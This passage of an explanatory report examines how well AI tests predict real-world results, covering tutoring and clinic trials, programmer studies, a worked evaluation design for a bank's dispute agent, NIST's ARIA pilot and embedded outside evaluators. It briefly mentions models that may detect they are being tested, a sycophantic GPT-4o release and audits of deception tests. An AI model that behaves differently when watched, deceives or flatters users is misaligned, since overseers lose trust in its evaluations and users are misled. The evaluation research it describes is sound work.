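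In Sierra Leone, by contrast, the teacher started each session and students worked with a partner. Humans also played a large role in an earlier British trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi. The platform opened a chat when a student's wrong answer revealed a misunderstanding, and expert tutors checked every message the AI drafted for 165 students. Students who had this help later solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for students with human tutors alone. The trial shows that a supervised AI tutor can teach well once a conversation has started, but in Tennessee conversations usually didn't start.

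Other differences could matter as much. Sierra Leone has a shortage of qualified teachers, so the AI may have replaced less good teaching there. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used other maths software in at least some of the comparison group's sessions. The students' starting points differed too. Gemini helped stronger students more, and the gain fell by 0.195 for each standard deviation that a student started below the average:

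0.258 − 0.195 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

So the estimate for a fairly weak student in Sierra Leone is close to the average gain in Tennessee, where every student in the trial had needed extra help. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, and the match may be a coincidence. But a school that adopted a tutor for its weakest students because of the 0.26 would be relying on a result that came mostly from other students.

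The 0.26 is also imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.49. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the final sample was 1,423 students with complete results, out of 1,763 who enrolled. The trial tested new lesson plans, work in pairs and Gemini as a package, so it can't show how much Gemini contributed. That is a serious limitation for a developer who wants to know whether a better model would teach better, though it hardly matters to a school that could adopt the whole package.

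### When teachers design the tool

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger trial than Maryland's and had the opposite result. The researchers helped instructors build whatever AI tools they thought their classes needed. Some built tutors that asked questions, while others built practice exams or simulated businesses for students to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes started at once and which waited a term. They compared exam results with those from earlier years, using only exams that students sat without AI.

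Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.06 to 0.59. Measures of engagement and satisfaction didn't change significantly. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their students. That is plausible, but no group received a standard chatbot for comparison, and an instructor who spends weeks building a tool may also pay more attention to the course. The trial is still good evidence that AI can improve what students know once they no longer have access to it, at least in applied science and maths courses.

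A teacher's involvement may also get children to use software they would otherwise ignore. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a maths tutor called Goblins, for which teachers chose the problems and students could talk to a cartoon version of their teacher. About half of 6,000 students in Arizona solved at least two problems a week. Students in another AI tutoring programme averaged two to five minutes a week instead of the intended two half-hour sessions, according to LA School Report. Goblins users also had higher maths scores, but they were not randomly assigned to use it, and keen students may have used it more.

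Even randomised trials in schools can lose much of their value when students drop out. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 standard deviations from an AI tutor for British science exams. But 31% of the students who took the first test did not take the last one, and more students dropped out of the comparison group than the tutored group. If the students who dropped out differed from those who stayed, the real effect could be smaller or larger.

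### From simulated cases to working clinics

In October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The system questions a simulated patient, orders tests and settles on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

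The journalist Dmytro Syzov (2026) pointed out that the doctors worked alone, while specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's. The emergency cases are a fairer guide to ordinary practice. But the study measured whether the system named the right diagnosis, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish any effect on patients. Most comparisons of AI with doctors have the same limitation, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*. Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

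The best evidence from working clinics comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

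*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much work it took to fit the tool into a visit. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then made the checks automatic. It considered running them when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions also raised red alerts for every gap in a patient's history, and clinicians start to ignore alerts when there are too many.

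Penda chose its model partly for speed, because advice is useless if it arrives after the decision. The model with the best score on written cases could have been too slow for the clinic.

Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the AI tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. The gains were larger after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. GPT-4.1's grades of the same kind of notes showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, so a study with only an AI grader would have reported a much larger benefit on that measure.

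Some of the same Penda staff and outside researchers then ran a randomised trial in Penda's clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts judged the main outcome, treatment failure.

| Study | Outcome | Result |
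|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI | Right diagnosis in very hard simulated cases | AI 83%, doctors 36% |
| Korom and colleagues | Diagnostic errors that doctors found in the notes | 16% fewer with the tool |
| Korom and colleagues | Patients who said they were not feeling better | 3.8% with the tool, 4.3% without; not significant |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | Odds 1.71 times as high with the tool |
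| Agweyu and colleagues | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without; not significant |

The tool clearly improved clinicians' notes, but it is uncertain whether it improved patients' health. One reason may be that reminding clinicians to write things down can improve the notes more than the care. In the randomised trial, Agweyu and colleagues also found no significant difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure.

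Another reason is that clinicians often didn't follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice about whether to follow it was justified only 28% of the time. Testing the model's advice alone would not have revealed this problem.

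The trial doesn't rule out an effect on health. The raw treatment failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but some clinics had very different numbers of patients in the two groups. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. Treatment failed for only about one patient in 50, so even a useful tool could prevent few failures in two weeks.

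An outcome measured after two weeks also misses some of the tool's most valuable benefits. A clinical officer named Njeri told an interviewer that the tool helped her notice a possible heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home (Michigan Public, 2026). A specialist confirmed the defect. Its consequences might have taken months or years to appear, so the trial could easily have recorded the same result if she had missed it. One case can't show how often the tool helps in this way.

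The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* also reports lower spending on antibiotics in the AI group, because clinicians chose cheaper ones. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, and the typical visit took 11 minutes in each. Better notes and a small saving may justify a tool that cost about four cents per patient, but a hospital would not expect those benefits from an 83% score in diagnosis.

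### Programmers with and without AI

Software companies can measure the effect of AI more easily than clinics can, since they record nearly every change to their code. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

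In one study, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and after finishing they still thought they had saved 20%. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, so they had less to learn from a model than a newcomer would. They also accepted fewer than half of the model's suggestions and spent time checking and correcting the rest. Benchmarks at the time didn't measure these effects because they scored models working alone.

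The 19% figure is now out of date. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and described the results in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. Both results were within the margin of error of no effect.

METR thinks these figures understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks for which AI was most useful. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. Fair comparisons with and without a tool become harder to make as an organisation depends on it more.

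METR also checked whether code that passes a benchmark is good enough for a project to use. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a reported bug from an open-source project and runs automatic tests on the model's fix. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Some fixes broke other code or didn't fully solve the problem, and others were too poorly written for a project that people have to maintain for years.

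Maintainers are also inconsistent. They rejected about a third of a set of human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and METR allowed for this when it calculated the share. The AI agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a fix after a reviewer objects. So the result means that half of the fixes needed more work, which the benchmark score doesn't count, not that they were worthless. The agents also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

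*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 programmers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per programmer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is a case of AI's benefits surviving in an ordinary workplace. But the count may overstate the gain, because programmers under orders to produce more can raise it by splitting one change into two. A low rate of reversals rules out many serious faults, but not code that nobody needed.

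According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

A simple calculation shows how both could be true. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and that design, review, testing and approval take the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the time for each release falls to

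0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so the team can produce about 1.3 times as many releases. Even if coding took no time at all, the increase would be only 56%. The 36% is chosen to fit the result, and some of the extra code may have been useless. But any company where people review the work will reach a similar limit unless it also speeds up the review.

### Where the benefits are lost

Low use accounts for much of the disappointment in schools, but not at Penda, where the tool checked every visit, or among METR's programmers, who used AI willingly. At Penda, good advice often failed to change what clinicians did. In software teams, AI's work had to wait for people to check, correct or approve it. An organisation can have all of these problems at once, and fixing the wrong one will achieve little. For example, a more accurate tutor would not have helped the Tennessee students who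 never wrote to it.

A benefit can also seem to vanish when researchers measure outcomes that the tool affects only indirectly. AI Consult acts on the clinician's decisions, but a patient's recovery also depends on the illness, the patient's finances and whether the patient takes the medicine. Similarly, an AI that writes code can't make people download the software. Effects on these later outcomes are likely to be smaller even if the tool works as intended, so a large effect on decisions followed by a small one on health isn't by itself evidence that the original test was wrong. The smaller effect does count against the claim people often base on the test, that patients or customers will be much better off.

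The clearest successes came where people adapted the tool or changed how they worked. Teachers in Sierra Leone planned lessons around Gemini, university instructors built tools for their own exams, and Penda rebuilt its alerts after watching clinicians ignore them. These results are harder to copy than software, because a school that buys the same model without the training and lesson plans gets only part of what the Sierra Leone trial tested.

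## How can a test be designed and checked so that its results carry over?

The schools and clinics in the previous section mostly found out what their tests had missed after they had adopted the tool. A developer can look for some of these gaps earlier. Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to handle chats from customers who dispute a card payment. It could take six steps:

1. State the claim it wants to make and the population the claim concerns.
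2. List the differences between the test and real use that could change the result.
3. Vary those differences in the test.
4. Check some of the cases with real people.
5. Publish a forecast.
6. Score the forecast after release.

### From a claim to a set of tests

A bank could claim that in the first three months after release, its customer-service agent will fail in fewer than 15% of the chats about disputed payments that customers start in its app. People can check that claim after release, unlike "the agent is 92% accurate", which doesn't specify what the agent does accurately or for whom. The bank has to define failure, for example as a chat that ends without the right next step, such as a refund, a form or a blocked card. It should count failures to block a card that a thief is using separately, because they are much worse than sending the wrong form. The claim also has to name the agent's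 version, instructions and tools.

The bank can list the differences by reading old chats between customers and staff, and asking the staff what usually goes wrong. Customers may explain themselves a little at a time, or not recognise a shop under the name on their statement. Some are frightened and a few are lying. The payments system may be slow on Monday mornings. The bank can leave out anything unlikely to affect the outcome, such as the colour of the chat window. Because this is a judgement, it should publish the list and let others object.

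The bank then runs the same disputes with and without each difference. It should also test the differences together, because two that do little harm separately can cause many failures when combined. Suppose the agent fails in 4% of chats when the customer is clear and the payments system is fast. A slow system alone raises this to 5%, and a vague customer alone raises it to 7%. If the two increases simply added up, the agent would fail in 8% of chats with both, but it fails in 20%. This is because the agent asks for the details again whenever the system times out, and a vague customer gives different details each time.

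### Adjusting for a different mix of customers

A test rarely contains the same mix of people as real use. If the bank knows the mix it expects, it can adjust the test result by reweighting:

expected failure in use = the sum over user groups of (failure rate in the group) × (group's share in use)

Suppose the bank divides its customers into three groups.

| Customer | Failure rate in the test | Share of the test | Share in use |
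|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the problem clearly | 4% | 70% | 50% |
| Explains it vaguely | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Fears that a thief is using the card now | 30% | 10% | 20% |

failure rate in the test = 0.7 × 4% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.8%

expected failure in use = 0.5 × 4% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 11%

More than half of the 11% comes from frightened customers, who made up only a tenth of the test. If the test had 400 chats, their 30% failure rate is based on only 40 chats, so it has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The bank would do better to oversample frightened customers and then weight the results, as in importance sampling.

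Reweighting corrects the size of each group but not the behaviour of the people in it. The simulated frightened customers may have answered every question in order, while real ones stop replying, or paste in a message from the thief and ask whether to obey it. If the agent fails with 45% of real frightened customers, the true rate is

0.5 × 4% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 45% = 14%

The bank could divide the group further, into customers who keep replying and customers who stop. But if every simulated customer kept replying, the test didn't measure a failure rate for those who stop, and reweighting the results can't provide one.

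### When is reweighting enough?

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) presents a general method for deciding whether researchers can apply a causal effect from an experiment to a new population that they can observe but can't experiment on. The paper calls the effect transportable if they can. Researchers first draw a diagram of what affects what and mark where the two populations may differ. From the diagram, they can work out whether the effect is transportable before seeing any data. If it is, the method also gives them what to measure in each population and how to combine the measurements.

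For the bank, the effect is the change in a dispute's outcome when the agent handles it instead of a member of staff. If the only mark in the diagram is on the mix of customers, reweighting the test results is enough. The bank takes the agent's failure rate in each customer group from the test and weights it by that group's share of old chats.

Suppose the bank also marks the way frightened customers respond to the agent. Old chats can't show this, because those customers were talking to staff. The bank has to observe some real frightened customers using the agent, or drop the claim for that group.

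The diagram can also show that a plausible adjustment is wrong. If the agent does worse in long chats, the bank might reweight its test results by the share of past chats with staff that were long. But an agent that misunderstands people makes chats longer, so that share is a poor guide to how many of the agent's chats will be long.

None of this mathematics can check the diagram. Wherever the bank leaves out a mark, it assumes that the test and real use are alike there, and it will get a wrong answer if they aren't. But somebody who handles disputes every day can look at the diagram and say what is missing.

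### Correcting many simulated customers with a few real ones

The bank could avoid simulated customers' errors by testing only with people, but that is expensive. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a statistical method that uses a small set of true results to correct a large set of predicted ones. The bank could use this method to test mostly with simulated customers and correct their results with those from a smaller group of people.

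Suppose the bank tests the agent on 4,000 disputes with simulated customers, using the mix of disputes it expects in actual use, and the agent fails in 11% of them. The bank then draws 400 more disputes at random from the same mix and has both a simulated customer and a person attempt each one. The agent fails in 12% of these disputes with simulated customers and 15% with people.

estimate = (average simulated result on the 4,000) + (average of human result − simulated result on the 400)

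estimate = 11% + (15% − 12%) = 14%

If the simulated customers are too easy, they are too easy in both sets, so the error cancels on average. The simulation adds more precision when the agent tends to fail on the same disputes with simulated customers as with people. Suppose that of the 400 disputes, the agent fails with both customers in 42, with only the person in 18, and with only the simulated customer in 6. The margin of error is then 2.6 points. With the 400 people alone it would be 3.5, and the bank would need about 740 people to reach 2.6.

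But if the two sets of failures were unrelated, adding the simulation would increase the margin to 4.8 points, so the bank would have done better to ignore it. A later form of the method, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out, deals with this by giving the simulation a weight, λ:

estimate = λ × (average simulated result on the 4,000) + (average of human result − λ × simulated result on the 400)

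With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the people.

| λ | Estimate | Margin if failures overlap as above | Margin if failures are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 0.75 | 14.25% | 2.4 points | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 14% | 2.6 points | 4.8 points |

*PPI++* (2023) shows how to choose λ from the data, and reports that the result is essentially never worse than using the data from people alone or the original method. This example assumes a generous overlap between simulated and real people's results. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients' success was only weakly related to which scenarios real people found hard, and a simulator like that would save the bank few or no recruits.

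The bank also has to decide how many people to recruit. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for this and warns that researchers who treat predictions as true results will recruit too few.

The method works only if the small and large samples come from the same distribution, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) assumes when it applies the method to simulated survey respondents. The bank must therefore draw the disputes at random and recruit people who are representative of the customers in its claim. If it recruits volunteers who are unusually comfortable with the app, the agent might fail with only 12% of them. The correction would then be zero and the estimate 11%, with a margin of error about as small as before. People who are paid to play customers also have no money at risk, so the method corrects the simulation towards their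 behaviour rather than that of customers who do.

A single correction can also be wrong for part of the population. The simulators discussed earlier were worse substitutes for some speakers than for others. The bank could calculate a separate correction for frightened customers, but it would be much less precise because only about 80 of the 400 disputes would involve them.

### Committing to a forecast

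The bank can now forecast a failure rate of 14%, with a range of 11.4% to 16.6%. It wanted to claim a rate below 15%, but part of the range is above that, so it has to improve the agent, test more people or make a weaker claim.

Before release, the bank should publish the forecast with the date, the agent's version, the definition of failure and the scoring instructions, or file them with its regulator if it has commercial reasons to keep them private. The forecast's range allows only for sampling error, so if a new scam spreads in the spring, the forecast could be wrong even though the bank did everything right.

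After release, staff who don't know the forecast should score a random sample of chats. Suppose they find a failure rate of 17%, which means the forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.2. To judge whether that is a good result, the bank should compare the forecast's error with that of a simple alternative, such as assuming the previous agent's failure rate. In OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, this alternative did about as well overall as the company's simulation. One forecast is also too few to judge the method. Over 20 forecasts with 95% ranges, about 19 of the outcomes should fall within their ranges.

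### NIST's three levels of testing

The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the same application in three ways. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing is meant to confirm what the application can do, red teaming to stress-test it, and field testing to see how people use it. In the pilot, model testing used a fixed list of prompts, red teamers tried to make the application break its rules, and field testers used it to find out something they wanted to know.

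Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. One task was to discuss a TV series without spoilers, which stood in for protecting private information. The others were to plan a meal around the user's diet and to plan a trip. An application broke the rules if it revealed forbidden information or withheld information the user was allowed to have, so it could not pass by refusing everything.

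Reviewers annotated 508 conversations, and NIST combined their judgements with the testers' questionnaire answers into a score from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. NIST (2025) published three examples.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

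NIST warns against comparing one application with another, because their tasks also differ. Comparing the three levels of testing for one application is more informative but still rough, because model testing has no users to question. The travel planner looked almost free of risk on the fixed prompts, but not when people used it.

The meal planner did much worse on the fixed prompts than with field testers. There were only eight fixed prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs, and one asked for the food "the more raw, the better". Few people would ask for that, so the fixed prompts may have exaggerated the risk. But the field testers may also have missed problems. The risk score was 2.03 based on their own answers and 3.56 based on reviewers' annotations of the field conversations, though the testers and reviewers answered partly different questions.

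The TV guide is the most useful example for the bank. Based on field testers' answers, it scored 0 for revealing spoilers but 5 for being unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. One would expect these scores from an application that avoids spoilers by saying very little. A bank that only checked whether its agent leaked account details could miss the same fault.

In all three examples, the overall score equals the highest score from the three levels. This is a cautious way to find problems, but it doesn't predict how often they will occur. The pilot didn't check whether people later cooked the meal or took the trip, so it can't show which level best predicts real outcomes. Even field testers worked from instructions that began with "Suppose you want to", in what NIST calls "pseudo-real world conditions".

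Scoring was also difficult. In one set of 741 judgements about whether an application had broken a rule, reviewers could not decide in 111. The bank should have two people score some of the same chats before it trusts its own failure rate.

### Releasing the agent in stages

The bank can give the agent to its customers in stages. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described similar stages for the company's models. OpenAI confines a model to isolated environments during research, tests its alignment and monitors it closely while employees use it, and adds protection against large-scale misuse when it releases the model to the public.

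At first, the bank's staff could check and correct every reply the agent drafts before the customer sees it. The bank should score the drafts, because the corrected replies would also reflect the staff's work. Next, the agent could handle 1% of disputes by itself, with staff ready to take over, and the bank could raise that share as long as failures stay within the forecast.

The bank should decide in advance when to stop the trial. Once the trial includes all kinds of customers, the bank could pause if the agent fails in more than 90 of the first 500 chats. The chance of this happening is less than 1% if the forecast failure rate of 14% is right, and about 85% if the true rate is 20%. The bank should also pause the release if the agent leaves even one card open during a theft.

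A small release can still miss rare failures, and fraudsters may not appear until they learn that the bank has an agent. The bank also has to monitor the right outcome, which OpenAI failed to do in its A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o. The bank would learn more from disputes that customers reopen a week later than from their ratings at the end of a chat.

A staged release is also an experiment on people who could lose money. The bank shouldn't give customers a version it has good reason to think is worse than its staff just to measure the difference. Google's researchers could reasonably give participants a deliberately bad shopping agent, because the participants had joined a study and were only looking at clothes. It would be indefensible to give a deliberately bad agent to somebody whose account is being emptied. The bank can tell all its customers that it tests new versions, offer them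 a person instead, repay anyone who loses money through the agent's mistakes, and keep frightened customers out of the early stages.

These protections make the results less representative. Without frightened customers, the expected failure rate falls from 14% to about 6%:

(0.5 × 4% + 0.3 × 10%) / 0.8 = 6.25%

A manager who saw 6% in the early stage might conclude that the forecast was far too pessimistic, when it was exactly right. The bank therefore needs a separate forecast for the customers in each stage. It should also expect some people to behave differently if they know somebody is studying the chat. A general notice to all customers probably changes behaviour less than a warning at the start of each conversation, but it is also easier to overlook.

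### What outside evaluators can see

The bank can score its own forecast because it has the records. Outside evaluators of AI models rarely see such data, and developers have usually given them only the model. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. By then, a model may already have caused harm inside the company. Such a test also shows little about the company's monitoring, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, with staff working inside a developer.

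In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain categories, and it decides what falls into them.

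A METR assessment that mostly predates this arrangement shows how much such a power can matter. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose the removals, but readers can't check much of its reasoning.

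In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI published seven principles for assessors, including that developers should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes all seven. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo, Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings) and Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory).

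Transluce's assessment is the closest to the bank's problem, because it will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for the six-week pilot, which starts in December:

- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends and decides on requests for more access.
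- OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Transluce can say publicly which requests OpenAI declined and how any restrictions affected its conclusions.
- A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation receives the full report.

Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on results about internal models could matter a great deal, because the public would not learn from the report about a fault that exists only in an unreleased model.

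Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the publication terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says that it falls short of Altman's promise.

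Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made a similar criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages, where they might learn of problems they hadn't thought to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

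The published terms mostly cover training, tests and OpenAI's internal use of its models, not conversations with customers. They may let outsiders judge whether a test was well designed, but not whether it predicted what happened after release. A company could let an evaluator check the test's predictions without showing anyone its customers' chats, by running the evaluator's grader on a random sample of them and returning only the counts. The evaluator would still need a way to check that the sample was random.
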